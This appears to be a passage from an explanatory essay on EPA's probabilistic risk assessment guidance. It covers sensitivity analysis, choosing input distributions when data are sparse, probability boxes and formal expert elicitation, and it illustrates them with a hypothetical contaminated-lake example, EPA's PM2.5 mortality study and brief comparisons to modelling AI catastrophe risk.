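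The lake example assumes that each virtual angler's intake stays the same for the whole period. Tier 3 also includes microexposure event analysis, which lets intake vary. The assessor divides the period into months or years, draws a new intake for each and adds them up. Years of high and low intake partly cancel out, which narrows the distribution of long-term averages. EPA warns that time steps of the wrong length can bias the high-end estimate, and that successive values for one person are often related. Tier 3 also covers geostatistics, which takes account of where each sample came from, and Bayesian methods, which update an initial judgment as data arrive.

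The assessor does not have to keep each method in its assigned tier. EPA considers it far more important that the people involved deliberate before moving to a more complex analysis, and that they document their reasons.

### When to stop

The manager can stop at any tier, and the simplest reason to stop is that the answer is clear. EPA also says a probabilistic assessment is not useful if the decision would be the same without it. But even at a site that plainly needs a cleanup, a distribution can help the manager decide how much of the chemical to remove. And if a point estimate is within the regulation's range, showing that it is at the 99th percentile can strengthen the case for leaving the site alone.

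Further calculation is no longer much help in the lake example. Under the Tier 3 assumptions, there is a 54% probability that the 95th percentile of risk is above one in 10,000. More iterations of the outer loop would only make that estimate more precise.

A survey of 100 randomly chosen local anglers could reduce the uncertainty more. If they reported their intake accurately, the log standard deviation for the uncertain median would fall from 0.5 to about 0.1, and there would be roughly a three in four chance that the new 90% interval lay entirely on one side of the limit. The manager can weigh the cost of the survey against that chance. EPA lists this kind of comparison as an advantage of probabilistic methods, because it estimates the value of information before anyone pays to collect it.

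However, a probabilistic assessment takes longer to review, and the agency may have to hire outside specialists and hold extra meetings to explain the results. EPA also warns that this kind of assessment can give a false impression of accuracy when data are sparse, and that its complexity may hide mistakes in the basic equation. In the lake example, if the slope factor were wrong by a factor of three, that error would be present in all three tiers and would matter more than anything done in Tiers 2 and 3.

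An assessor who is short of data can still go beyond Tier 1 by using a rough preliminary distribution to test how much the result depends on a poorly known input. If the result depends on it very little, the choice of distribution hardly matters and the work can continue. If the result depends on it heavily, the assessor has to tell the manager, who may decide to pay for better data.

Sometimes no better data are available, for example because a new study would be too expensive or would not reduce the uncertainty. EPA says it may then be necessary to leave the tiered process. The assessor can still report the probabilistic results, but the manager may want to give more weight to the point estimate.

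An AI catastrophe model would probably reach this position in its first round, since its most important inputs have only preliminary distributions and no survey could improve them. Falling back on the point estimate makes sense at a Superfund site, where the agency's standard values for intake and body weight come from studies of people. In an AI model, the point estimate would come from the same judgments as the distribution, so it would be no more reliable.

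## Finding out which inputs matter

Usually only a few inputs in a risk equation have much effect on the result, and an assessor uses sensitivity analysis to find them. Under EPA's Principle 1, the assessor runs a preliminary sensitivity analysis before choosing any distributions. Under Principle 2, only the inputs and exposure routes that prove important need distributions, and the others can stay as point estimates. Condition 3 requires the final report to include the sensitivity results, so that a reviewer can check that the assessor focused on the right inputs.

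The preliminary analysis is partly circular. To rank the inputs, the assessor has to know roughly how much each one varies, which the later work is supposed to establish. EPA has the assessor start with preliminary distributions, so a wrong guess can change the ranking. In the lake example, fish intake has a log standard deviation of 1.0 and years of fishing has one of 0.8, so intake matters more. A first guess of 1.1 for years of fishing would have reversed the order.

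The RAGS 3A appendix *Sensitivity Analysis* (2001) covers the usual measures and applies them to hypothetical workers who swallow a chemical in tap water and soil. The example concerns an illness other than cancer, so the result is the ratio of the dose to the reference dose.

### Measures for point estimates

The simplest Tier 1 measure is each exposure route's share of the total:

Share = risk from one route / total risk

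In EPA's high-end estimate, water contributes 1.02 and soil 0.15 to a ratio of 1.17, so water's share is 87% and an assessor might reasonably concentrate on it. These percentages are only illustrative, because the soil inputs EPA lists give about half of the 0.15. A route's percentage share is misleading when the route is minor on average but major for some people, such as workers who bring their own water and swallow a lot of soil.

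The second measure, the sensitivity ratio, applies to single inputs:

Sensitivity ratio = % change in result / % change in input

The assessor changes one input, usually by 5% or across its whole plausible range, and holds the others fixed. For the lake, a 5% increase in either fish intake or years of fishing raises the risk by 5%, so the ratio of the percentage change in risk to the percentage change in the input is 1 for both. Every input that multiplies the others has a ratio of 1, however much it varies, so the ratio can't be used to rank them.

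For an input in the denominator, such as body weight, the ratio depends on the size of the change. It is −0.95 for a 5% increase and −0.67 for a 50% increase. When the equation adds up several exposure routes and an input multiplies only one of them, the input's ratio equals that route's share of the total, which the assessor already knew.

In the workers' example, exposure frequency, the number of days a year at work, has the highest ratio because it multiplies both routes. But it accounts for only about 3% of the variance in the result of EPA's simulation, because most of the workers have similar schedules. EPA concludes that the ratio is better for finding the dominant route than the dominant input. The ratio is more useful in complicated models, such as those for how a chemical moves through soil and groundwater, where the ratios do differ.

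The sensitivity score corrects for this by including the input's spread:

Sensitivity score = sensitivity ratio × (standard deviation / mean)

Exposure frequency now drops to 0.13, well below water intake at 0.50. Years on the job vary more than any other input in the example but score zero. For illnesses other than cancer, the assessor averages the dose over the period of exposure, so the number of years cancels out of the equation. For the lake, fish intake scores 1.31 and years of fishing score 0.95.

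The score works only if the assessor has a decent estimate of the input's spread. EPA also allows the range (maximum minus minimum) in place of the standard deviation. But a lognormal input has no maximum until the assessor chooses one, so the score would depend on that choice.

### Measures for simulations

In Tier 2 all the inputs vary at once, and the assessor can look for patterns in the thousands of results. EPA suggests starting with scatter plots of the result against each input. In the workers' example, the points for water intake follow a rising line, while those for soil intake form a shapeless cloud. A plot can also show a curved relationship that a single summary number would miss. However, each plot shows only one input, so it can hide an effect that depends on two inputs together.

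The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

r = covariance of input and result / (standard deviation of input × standard deviation of result)

Its square is the fraction of the result's variance that a straight line explains. A few extreme values can have a large influence on it. The Spearman correlation avoids this by replacing each value with its rank, from smallest to largest. With no ties, n simulated results, and d for the difference between an input's rank and the result's rank in each one, the formula is:

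Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n³ − n)

Pearson and Spearman correlations can disagree about which input ranks first. For the workers, the Pearson correlation is 0.64 for water intake and 0.58 for the fraction of the chemical absorbed from water. The Spearman correlations are 0.60 and 0.67, so absorption ranks higher. EPA says the likely reason is that the water distribution has no upper limit and occasionally produces huge values, while the fraction absorbed cannot exceed 1. Both correlations can be near zero for an important input if the risk falls and then rises again as the input increases.

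For a product of independent lognormal inputs like the lake equation, there is an exact alternative. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of the logarithms add up:

Share of log variance = (input's log standard deviation)² / sum of all such squares

Fish intake contributes 1.0² = 1.00 and years of fishing 0.8² = 0.64, out of a total of 1.64. The table compares the measures for the lake, all calculated from formulas.

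| Measure | Fish intake | Years of fishing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity ratio | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity score | 1.31 | 0.95 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Share of log variance | 61% | 39% |

Crystal Ball, a spreadsheet program that EPA used for its examples, squares the Spearman correlations and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For the lake, this also gives 61% and 39%.

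Regression fits one equation to all the inputs together:

Result = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + error

Each b depends on the units of its input, so the assessor multiplies it by the input's standard deviation and divides by the result's. (One passage in *Sensitivity Analysis* has this ratio upside down.) Another option is the relative partial sum of squares. The assessor fits the equation with and without an input and records how much less of the variation it explains:

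Relative partial sum of squares = 100 × (explained with input − explained without it) / total variation

R², the fraction of the variation that the equation explains, is a check on both. If it is well below 1, a straight-line equation is a poor summary of the model and the rankings are less reliable. For the lake, R² would be only 0.63, even though intake and years of fishing completely determine the risk, because the equation adds the inputs while the model multiplies them. If the assessor takes logarithms of the risk and both inputs, R² is exactly 1. R² also rises whenever the assessor adds another input, even a useless one, unless the software adjusts for this.

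All these measures describe the whole distribution, while the decision usually depends on the upper end. EPA therefore suggests repeating the analysis on only the results above the 90th percentile, where a different input may have the largest effect. Another way is to test whether an input's values differ between those high-risk results and the rest. With 5,000 simulated results, though, this test can detect differences too small to matter.

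In Tier 3 the assessor applies the same measures first to variability and then to uncertainty, and the rankings may not match. In one EPA example, the average soil concentration accounts for more than half the uncertainty in the 95th percentile of risk. Increasing the number of soil samples from 25 to 50 lowers the top of the 90% interval from 22 in a million to 9.5 in a million. A Tier 2 analysis with a fixed concentration would miss this, because a constant cannot contribute to variance. The refuge assessment used a fixed concentration, and the inputs that mattered in its sensitivity analysis were instead years on the job, soil intake, body weight and how much soil sticks to skin.

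### Inputs that act together

EPA's appendix does not cover Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, although it allows other methods. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) describes variance-based indices of this kind as the recommended practice in sensitivity analysis. The first-order index is:

S = variance of the average result at each value of the input / total variance

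The assessor finds the first-order sensitivity index for fish intake by fixing intake at one value, averaging the risk over all possible numbers of years spent fishing, and repeating this for other intake values. The index is high if those averages differ a lot. The total index also includes all of the input's interactions with other inputs.

For the lake, the first-order index is 41% for intake and 22% for years of fishing. The remaining 37% comes from the interaction between the two, since an extra gram of fish a day adds more risk for someone who fishes for thirty years than for someone who fishes for two. The total indices are 78% and 59%, which sum to more than 100% because both include the interaction. The interaction disappears on the logarithmic scale, so the 61% and 39% describe the same model more simply.

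Interactions matter more when harm requires several things to happen at once. Suppose a tank overflows into the lake only if a pump and its alarm both fail, and each fails independently with a probability of 10%. The pump and the alarm each have a first-order index of only 9%, so an assessor who screened on that index might drop both. But each has a total index of 91%. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) therefore treats an input as unimportant only if its total index is close to zero.

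*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) notes that the indices require a lot of computing. Ten inputs can be combined in about a thousand ways, each with its own index, so analysts usually calculate just the first-order and total indices. The usual way of dividing the variance also assumes that the inputs are independent. And the site manager compares the 95th percentile with the limit, not the variance. An input can account for a large share of the variance because of a few extreme results far above that percentile.

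### Dropping an input too early

EPA tells assessors to take "great care not to prematurely or unjustifiably eliminate" inputs or exposure routes from the probabilistic analysis. Assessors have to list in their report whatever they left out and discuss the reasons thoroughly. EPA also wants the assessor and manager to keep reviewing the fixed values, so that nobody mistakes them for real constants.

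In the lake example, years of fishing ranks second of the two inputs on every measure that can rank them, so an assessor short of time might fix it at its median of nine years. The 95th percentile of risk would then fall from 1.06 to 0.67 in 10,000, and the lake would pass. Fixing it at the high-end value of 34 years would instead raise the 95th percentile to 2.5 in 10,000, and the lake would fail.

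Even individually trivial inputs can add up. Suppose the lake equation had five more independent lognormal inputs, each with a log standard deviation of 0.2. Each would account for only about 2% of the log variance, but leaving out all five would lower the estimated 95th percentile from 1.20 to 1.06 in 10,000.

EPA sets no numerical threshold for an important input, so assessors judge case by case. It sees some advantage in fixing minor inputs at single values, because discussion can then concentrate on the inputs that matter. But it acknowledges that people may distrust an assessment that leaves out some of the variation. It says it may be prudent to keep the distributions for minor inputs, which takes very little effort when they are already available.

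### Trying a different model

Assessors calculate all of these measures by varying the inputs to a fixed equation, so the measures can't show whether the equation itself is right. For example, if cooking removed half the chemical from the fish, a loss the equation leaves out, every angler's risk would halve and the 95th percentile would fall to 0.53 in 10,000. The shares of log variance would still be 61% and 39%, because the missing factor is the same for everyone.

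Under Principle 1, the assessor therefore tries alternative plausible models during the preliminary analysis, before putting much work into any one equation. EPA wants the assessor to look for important differences in both the middle and the tails of the distribution, and notes that desktop computers make such trials practical.

One alternative for the lake is to let the chemical's concentration change over time. The equation assumes that the concentration in the fish stays at 0.5 mg/kg for as long as anyone fishes there. If the source has instead stopped and the concentration halves every ten years from now on, someone who fishes there for the next 34 years would take in as much of the chemical as in 13 years at the present level.

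| Result for the lake | Constant concentration | Halving every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of risk, per 10,000 | 1.06 | 0.56 |
| Anglers above one in 10,000 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Intake's share of log variance | 61% | 77% |
| Years of fishing's share | 39% | 23% |

Changing the model reverses the decision at the 95th percentile and makes years of fishing a much less important input. An assessor who had examined only the first equation might have paid for a survey of how long people fish there, when it would have been more useful to find out how fast the chemical is disappearing.

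The manager could check this by sampling the fish again in five years. Under the second model, the concentration would be down by about 29%. EPA's considerations for choosing a model include its theoretical basis, peer review and any relevant field tests. Rival models of an AI catastrophe can't be field-tested, but the assessor can still run each one and report how far the results differ. This comparison covers only the models that somebody has thought of, and they may all share a mistake, as both versions of the lake equation would if the slope factor were wrong.

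## Choosing an input distribution when data are sparse or absent

Fish intake influences the lake result more than any other varying input, so the assessor needs a distribution for it that a reviewer will accept. Under Principle 3, the assessor uses all available information about an input, both qualitative and quantitative. EPA suggests starting with questions such as what the input's limits are and whether its values are skewed. It clearly prefers the kinds of evidence near the top of this table, though it doesn't formally rank them.

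| Evidence | EPA's test | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements at the site | Sound sampling, with attention to the tails | The sampling method and the quality of the tail data |
| Surrogate data from elsewhere | A justification for using them at this site | Differences between the two populations, and the likely bias |
| A mechanism that suggests a type of curve | A clear explanation, consistent with any data | The reasoning, and how well the curve fits |
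| A plausible range with an assumed shape | No acceptable data, or a screening study | The basis for the range, and the effect of other shapes |
| Judgment alone | Inadequate data on something experts can judge | That it is judgment, and its effect on the result |

### Measurements from the site or from elsewhere

Under Principle 5, an assessor collecting new data should sample at random from the exposed population and cover the relevant places and periods. EPA suggests sampling in two stages, using the first results to decide how many more people to include. It also recommends paying particular attention to the tails, where information is usually poorest. In a random survey of 100 anglers, only about five would eat more than the true 95th-percentile amount. A survey large enough to estimate the median well may therefore include too few people in the part of the distribution on which the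 cleanup decision depends.

Superfund assessors usually take intake rates and exposure durations from published studies. These often provide surrogate data, which are measurements of a population that resembles the one at the site but isn't part of it. Principle 4 allows surrogate data if the assessor can justify them, and EPA says they may be reasonable for inputs such as body weight, time in the shower, weekly work hours and fish consumption. The Tier 3 analysis of the lake used surrogate data for fish consumption, with a median of 8 grams a day from anglers in another state.

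An assessor justifies surrogate data by noting each difference between the surrogate population and the population being assessed, and discussing its effect. Sometimes the direction of the bias is clear. For example, measurements of arsenic in the air near smelters will overestimate the average American's exposure, though they can still support a high-end estimate. When the direction isn't clear, EPA warns against assuming one without evidence.

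Analysts can sometimes adjust the data. Suppose half the anglers in the other state's survey were retired and averaged 20 grams a day, while the rest averaged 10, for an overall average of 15 grams. If only a quarter of the local anglers are retired, reweighting lowers the average to 12.5 grams. EPA also recommends collecting at least a small amount of local data to check that the borrowed distribution is reasonable.

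### How representative the data have to be

EPA asked 21 experts to discuss this question at a workshop in April 1998. EPA's *Report of the Workshop on Selecting Input Distributions for Probabilistic Assessments* (1999) records their individual views and is not agency guidance. Many of the experts disliked the word "representative" and preferred to ask whether data were adequate, or useful and informative, for the assessment's purpose. They thought an assessor had to define who is exposed to what, when, where, why and how before answering that.

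Almost all data used in risk assessment are unrepresentative in some way, so the participants tested whether this matters by making plausible adjustments to the data and seeing whether the decision changes. They also suggested asking, "Are the data good enough to replace an assumption?" The same data can be adequate for one purpose and not for another. Studies of how much soil children swallow might be good enough to estimate an average but not a distribution or a high-end value.

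Some participants initially wanted any adjustment to err on the side of protecting health. Others replied that exaggerating one risk can draw attention and money away from another. Overall, the group recommended aiming for accuracy and letting the decision maker add a margin of safety openly.

These views support the looser reading of "adequate supporting data" in the 1997 policy, under which data are adequate if they suit the purpose. But the participants were discussing imperfect data, not missing data. Their closing list includes the view that a good probabilistic assessment needs adequate data even when its objective is well defined.

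### Using the data directly or fitting a curve

An assessor with acceptable data can use the measurements directly in the simulation as an empirical distribution, which gives each of n measurements a probability of 1/n. In its basic form, this distribution cannot generate a value above the largest measurement. If the assessor surveys 20 anglers, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of them eats as much fish as the true 95th percentile. The assessor can extend the distribution to a plausible maximum or attach an exponential tail, but either requires judgment.

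The alternative is to fit a standard curve. The assessor chooses a family, such as the lognormal, and estimates its parameters from the data. For a lognormal, these are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. A fitted curve is compact and extends beyond the measurements, but some statisticians object that the smoothing distorts real information. The workshop participants regarded the choice between the two approaches as mostly a matter of preference and asked EPA not to impose a rule.

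EPA prefers that assessors choose a family of distributions based on the process that produces the variation. Adding many varying quantities tends to produce a normal distribution, and multiplying them tends to produce a lognormal one. The waiting time between independent events that occur at a constant rate follows an exponential distribution. Limits can also rule out a family. For example, a lognormal distribution is unsuitable for the fraction of a chemical that the body absorbs, because it has no upper limit and the fraction cannot exceed 100%. But the process suggests only the type of distribution, so an assessor who has good reason to think that fish intake is lognormal still doesn't know whether the median is 8 grams or 80.

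The choice of distribution family can make a large difference in the upper tail. EPA's RAGS 3A appendix on selecting distributions fits both a lognormal curve and a beta curve, which has a fixed minimum and maximum, to published percentiles for the amount of soil young children swallow, in mg per day.

| Percentile | Published | Beta | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 45 | 44 | 31 |
| 90th | 186 | 165 | 216 |
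| 95th | 208 | 205 | 375 |
| 99th | 225 | 322 | 3,346 |

Both curves are within about 16% of the published figure at the 90th percentile. At the 99th percentile, the lognormal curve gives ten times as much soil as the beta curve and fifteen times the published figure. EPA concludes that the beta curve is the better choice here.

The workshop participants disagreed about how much anyone can know beyond the largest measurement. One said that "when we go beyond the data, we know nothing", while another thought that similar but better-studied quantities could be a guide. Christopher Frey, who chaired the workshop, showed what happens with only nine measurements of a pollutant. He fitted a lognormal curve, drew 2,000 simulated sets of nine measurements from it and fitted a new curve to each. The curves differed most in the tails. A worse choice of curve can make a tail look more precise. When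 he repeated the exercise with a normal curve, the upper tail looked less uncertain, but the lower tail included impossible negative concentrations.

### What a goodness-of-fit test can show

A goodness-of-fit test starts from the hypothesis that the data are a random sample from the chosen curve. It gives a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if that hypothesis is true. A very low p-value is a reason to reject the curve. A high one does not confirm the curve, because the same data may also fit several others.

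The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves:

D = largest value of |F_data(x) − F_fitted(x)|

With 20 measurements and the usual 5% cutoff, the test rejects a curve chosen in advance only if D is above about 0.29. If a curve has 70% of anglers eating less than 15 grams a day, but only 45% of those surveyed do, it still passes as long as that gap of 0.25 is the largest. With 2,000 measurements the threshold falls to about 0.03, and the test may reject a curve over a difference too small to affect any decision. One workshop participant worried that strictly requiring curves to pass such tests would discourage data collection, since a curve is less likely to be rejected when there are few data.

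This test is also most sensitive near the median. The Anderson-Darling test gives more weight to the tails, so it is usually more relevant to a cleanup decision. Whichever test the assessor uses, EPA warns against using software to try a long list of curves, picking the one with the best score and reporting that the test did not reject it.

The workshop participants unanimously preferred to judge a fitted curve by plotting it against the data. They were generally willing to overrule a test that rejected a curve because of a few odd points in an unimportant part of the distribution, as long as the assessor explained why. An observer cautioned that he would rather defend a distribution in court with a quantitative model than with a graph.

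### A range with an assumed shape

Suppose no usable survey exists and the assessor knows only that fish intake is between 1 and 60 grams a day. RAGS 3A lists preliminary distributions for such cases, including the uniform and triangular shapes described earlier. They are mainly for screening inputs, not for estimating risk. Under Principle 3, the assessor should choose the widest family of distributions consistent with current knowledge and test whether other shapes would change the conclusions.

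The next table compares three shapes. The triangular distribution has its peak at 8 grams. The log-uniform distribution gives the same probability to every doubling, so an intake between 1 and 2 grams is as likely as one between 30 and 60. The last two columns combine each shape with the lake's usual distribution for years of fishing, one using a maximum intake of 60 grams and the other 120.

| Shape | Median intake, g/day | 95th percentile of intake, g/day | 95th percentile of risk, per 10,000 | Same, if the maximum is 120 g/day |
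|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 30.5 | 57 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Triangular | 20.8 | 48 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Log-uniform | 7.7 | 49 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

According to EPA, the range of a model's results generally depends more on the ranges of the inputs than on their shapes. This looks right for the 95th percentile of intake, which varies only from 48 to 57 grams across the three shapes. But median intake varies by a factor of four, and part of that difference carries over to the upper tail of risk, because someone with a moderate intake can still have a high risk after many years of fishing. The 95th percentile of risk varies by a factor of 1.7 across the shapes, while doubling the maximum intake multiplies it by 1.8 to 2.0, so EPA's statement holds here by a small margin. It would fail if the assessor were sure of the maximum to within about 20%.

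RAGS 3A cites experiments in which changing the shapes of the input distributions, while holding each input's mean and variance constant, had little effect on the tail of the risk distribution. An assessor who has only a range cannot hold them constant, because choosing a shape also determines the mean. For the lake, the mean intake is 30.5 grams with the uniform distribution, 23 with the triangular and 14 with the log-uniform.

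The distribution's shape matters more as the input's range gets wider. Suppose an input to an AI catastrophe model is a probability that could be anywhere from one in a million to one in ten. Its median would be 5% with a uniform distribution and 0.03% with a log-uniform one.

### The dispute over assumed shapes

One defence of assumed shapes is the maximum-entropy principle. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and for a density curve f(x) the formula is:

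H = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx

Under the maximum entropy principle, the assessor chooses the distribution with the highest entropy that agrees with the known facts, adding as little as possible to them. If only the minimum and maximum are known, that distribution is uniform. For intakes from 1 to 60 grams, the entropy is 4.08 for the uniform distribution, 3.88 for the triangular and 3.46 for the log-uniform. The preliminary distributions in RAGS 3A are based partly on this principle, although EPA notes that they are credible only if the underlying information is accurate and unbiased. The principle also makes it harder for an assessor to pick a shape for the convenient answer it gives.

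The result depends on the scale of measurement. If the assessor works with the logarithm of intake instead, the log-uniform distribution has the highest entropy, and the median intake falls from 30.5 grams to 7.7 grams. Someone who knows only the range has no obvious reason to prefer either scale.

Critics also object that an assumed shape makes ignorance look like knowledge. EPA acknowledges some controversy over using these shapes without data, and it warns generally about false accuracy when data are sparse. The uniform distribution for the lake implies that half the anglers eat more than 30 grams a day, but the assessor doesn't know that. The objection seems strongest when the distribution is meant to describe variability, because entropy describes the assessor's information, and a lack of measurements doesn't make anglers' diets more evenly spread. If the distribution describes uncertainty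 about a single quantity, the assessor can at least defend it as a statement of belief.

With a probability box, the assessor doesn't have to choose the distribution's shape. The assessor draws two cumulative curves and claims only that the true curve lies between them. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) reviews ways to build these boxes from data or theory, and to combine boxes from sources that agree or conflict. A Dempster-Shafer structure, which is closely related, assigns probabilities to ranges of values instead of single values. *Constructor* (Ferson, Hajagos and colleagues, 2005) describes software that helps an analyst build probability boxes from measurements and expert judgment.

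If the assessor knows only that the lake's anglers eat between 1 and 60 grams of fish a day, every angler could eat 1 gram or every angler could eat 60. The 95th percentile of risk could then be anywhere from 0.06 to 3.6 in 10,000. If the assessor also knows that the median is 8 grams and that intake is unrelated to years of fishing, the bounds narrow to 0.36 and 2.7. Both intervals include the limit of one in 10,000, so the assessor cannot say whether the lake passes. All three distributions in the table put the lake over the limit, but that result came from their assumed shapes rather than from what the assessor knew about the anglers.

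But the bounds may be too wide to help anyone decide. An assessor who found no defensible limits on the probability of an AI catastrophe would have a box running from 0 to 1.

### When no distribution is defensible

An assessor may still be able to base a distribution on judgment alone, either informally or through a formal elicitation, in which experts answer structured questions. EPA warns that such distributions may be considerably biased and that, without explicit documentation, readers may give them the same weight as distributions based on hard data. If they appreciably affect the result, the assessor must highlight this in the discussion of uncertainty.

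When an influential input has too few data and is not suitable even for expert judgment, RAGS 3A calls for a point estimate that protects health. At the lake this might be the maximum of 60 grams a day, which puts the 95th percentile of risk at 3.6 in 10,000, the top of the wider probability box. The estimate is safe but may lead to an unnecessary cleanup.

The assessor can also run separate scenarios. Participants in EPA's workshop suggested this for inputs that cannot reasonably be given a probability distribution. In RAGS 3A, EPA strongly recommends a separate simulation for each competing model or distribution. Suppose the assessor goes back to the lognormal distribution for intake and tries medians of 4, 8 and 16 grams. The 95th percentile of risk is 0.53, 1.06 and 2.1 in 10,000, respectively, so the lake passes only in the lowest scenario. The report has to state that the scenarios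 have no probabilities attached, because a reader may otherwise assume that they are equally likely.

The assessor can also report the median intake at which the lake would fail, about 7.6 grams a day. The manager then only has to judge whether typical intake is above that amount. This threshold still depends on the assumed spread among anglers. If the log standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1.0, the threshold falls to 5.8 grams a day.

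The assessor can describe whatever remains qualitatively, as Principle 10 allows. At the lake, the assessor might rank intake above years of fishing and explain that the only intake survey comes from another state and is biased in an unknown direction. The assessor should also state that the simulation leaves out uncertainty about the slope factor. A manager cannot compare this description with a limit of one in 10,000, but can use it to decide how far to trust the calculated risk and whether to pay for a local survey.

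## Turning expert judgment into an input distribution

Under Principle 6, an assessor who lacks usable measurements can use expert judgment, as long as the report discloses this and the possible bias. EPA defines an expert as someone who has superior knowledge from training and experience, has access to the relevant information and can use it, and is recognized as an expert by either their peers or the people conducting the study. An assessor could therefore meet the recognition requirement by declaring a colleague qualified, without any recognition from the colleague's peers.

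At the lake, an informal approach might be a phone call to a local fisheries biologist. The biologist says that the median angler probably eats about 8 grams of fish a day, and that a median below 3.5 or above 18 would be surprising. If the assessor treats those limits as the 5th and 95th percentiles, a lognormal curve through them has this log standard deviation:

ln(18 / 3.5) / (2 × 1.645) = 0.50

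This is the same distribution as in the Tier 3 analysis, but the biologist never explained what "surprising" meant. If it meant a 1% chance of falling outside the range, the log standard deviation would be only 0.32. In a formal elicitation, the assessor asks for the percentiles directly, follows a written procedure and records the reasons for each answer.

### When EPA considers elicitation suitable

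EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) presents the views of a task force of agency staff on formal expert elicitation. The method grew out of decision theory in the 1950s, and EPA has used it since the late 1970s, mainly for air pollution rules. The task force thought it could help where traditional research is not feasible or the data do not exist yet, though it is usually only one of several ways to deal with the gap.

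The task force's list of good practices covers a clear definition of the problem, a suitable structure, the choice of staff and experts, a written protocol with training, checks on the judgments, documentation and peer review. The task force did not present the list as official guidance or policy, because it had not formally consulted a range of people inside and outside the agency. An assessor can therefore meet the eight conditions of 1997 without following the white paper.

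In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Granger Morgan, a professor of engineering and public policy, distinguishes topics on which experts know enough to make informed predictions from topics that have no such experts. Morgan also warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*.

### The steps of a formal elicitation

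There is no single standard procedure. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) covers three methods, which differ mainly in how they combine experts' opinions. In the Delphi method, experts see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. In the Sheffield method, a facilitator helps the group agree on one distribution. In Cooke's method, the analyst weights the experts by their performance on test questions.

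Many of the steps are the same whichever method the assessor uses. At the lake they might go like this:

1. Define a quantity that someone could in principle measure. One check is the clairvoyance test, which asks whether an all-knowing person could answer without needing more information. "How much fish do people here eat?" fails. "Among adults who ate fish from the lake last year, what was the median intake in grams per day?" comes much closer.
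2. Select experts by criteria that another assessor could apply again.
3. Give all the experts the same evidence, including the survey from the other state and its known faults.
4. Train them against overconfidence. People often start from a familiar figure and adjust it too little, a habit called anchoring, which makes their ranges too narrow.
5. Interview each expert, asking for the extremes before the median so that the median does not become an anchor.
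6. Record the reasons for each number, and ask about evidence for the opposite view.
7. Show the experts what their answers imply, such as the total catch from the lake, and let them revise.
8. Decide whether to combine the distributions.

The training matters because overconfidence can change the result a good deal. An expert is well calibrated if the true value falls inside their 90% intervals 90% of the time. Suppose the biologist's 90% intervals contain it only 60% of the time. The range from 3.5 to 18 grams is then a 60% interval, and the log standard deviation should be 0.97 instead of 0.50. The 90% interval for the lake's 95th percentile of risk widens from 0.46–2.4 to 0.21–5.2 in 10,000.

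### The study of fine particles and mortality

EPA commissioned a formal expert elicitation to estimate how much mortality falls when the air contains less PM2.5, airborne particles up to 2.5 micrometres across. Avoided deaths accounted for 85% to 95% of the monetary benefits in several of its air pollution analyses. In 2002 a National Research Council committee had advised EPA to develop distributions for its main uncertainties, using formal elicitation where data were limited or conflicting. Published confidence intervals cover only statistical error, but experts, as EPA explained in the study's appendices, can also consider other kinds of scientific evidence.

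The effect of particles on mortality is a human dose-response relation, which the 1997 policy on probabilistic methods did not cover. EPA had therefore set no conditions for accepting the kind of input it was eliciting. It needed the results to estimate the benefits of national rules, not to assess risk at a particular site.

The consulting firm Industrial Economics started with a pilot, *An Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2004), which interviewed five experts from two National Academy of Sciences committees. Their median estimates ranged from zero to a 0.7% fall in annual mortality for each microgram per cubic metre (µg/m³) of PM2.5 removed, and the combined mean was 0.33%. Three of them put the chance that long-term exposure caused any deaths at about even or slightly lower.

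Reviewers wanted the experts to be able to talk to one another and worried that the experts might anchor on individual studies. Several also had doubts about the combined estimate. The interviews had felt rushed because each expert had to produce separate distributions for short-term and long-term exposure in one eight-hour day. Industrial Economics changed all of this for the full study, *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006). Roman and colleagues later published the findings in a journal article, *Expert Judgment Assessment of the Mortality Impact* (2008).

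### How the firm chose the twelve experts

Industrial Economics searched sixty years of literature on air pollution and health, counted authorships, and picked the 32 highest-ranking authors as nominators. It divided them at random into four groups of eight and gave each group slightly different criteria, such as knowledge of biological mechanisms or of the weaknesses in existing studies. Each nominator could name ten people, but not themselves, and 25 of the 32 replied.

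The firm invited the two people with the most nominations in each group, plus the leading remaining candidate, for a total of nine. It stopped at nine partly because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to go through an extra process before collecting information from more than nine people. But most of the nine were epidemiologists, so EPA asked the Health Effects Institute, a research organization, for names from other fields, and the firm recruited three more. The final panel had eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one physician. Eight other people had declined, mostly because of the time involved.

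The procedure limited the firm's control over who took part, but it favoured people who had published a lot on the subject, and eight of the twelve experts had been on the list of nominators. The panel also included Douglas Dockery and Arden Pope, who led the two studies the experts relied on most. A critic could object that they were judging their own work, but without them the panel would have lacked two of the people who knew the data best.

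### The question and the interviews

The firm asked the experts to estimate the true percentage change in annual deaths from all causes among US adults if the annual average concentration of PM2.5 fell permanently by 1 µg/m³ across the country. They had to include the effects of both long-term and short-term exposure. They gave a minimum, a maximum, and the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for concentrations from 4 to 30 µg/m³.

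The wording took sixteen months to develop. More than thirty scientists discussed the plans at a symposium, and two EPA scientists went through full-length trial interviews. In January 2006 the panel met to review the evidence and practise giving probabilities, though three members could not attend. Each expert also received more than 150 papers, along with background data on the US population.

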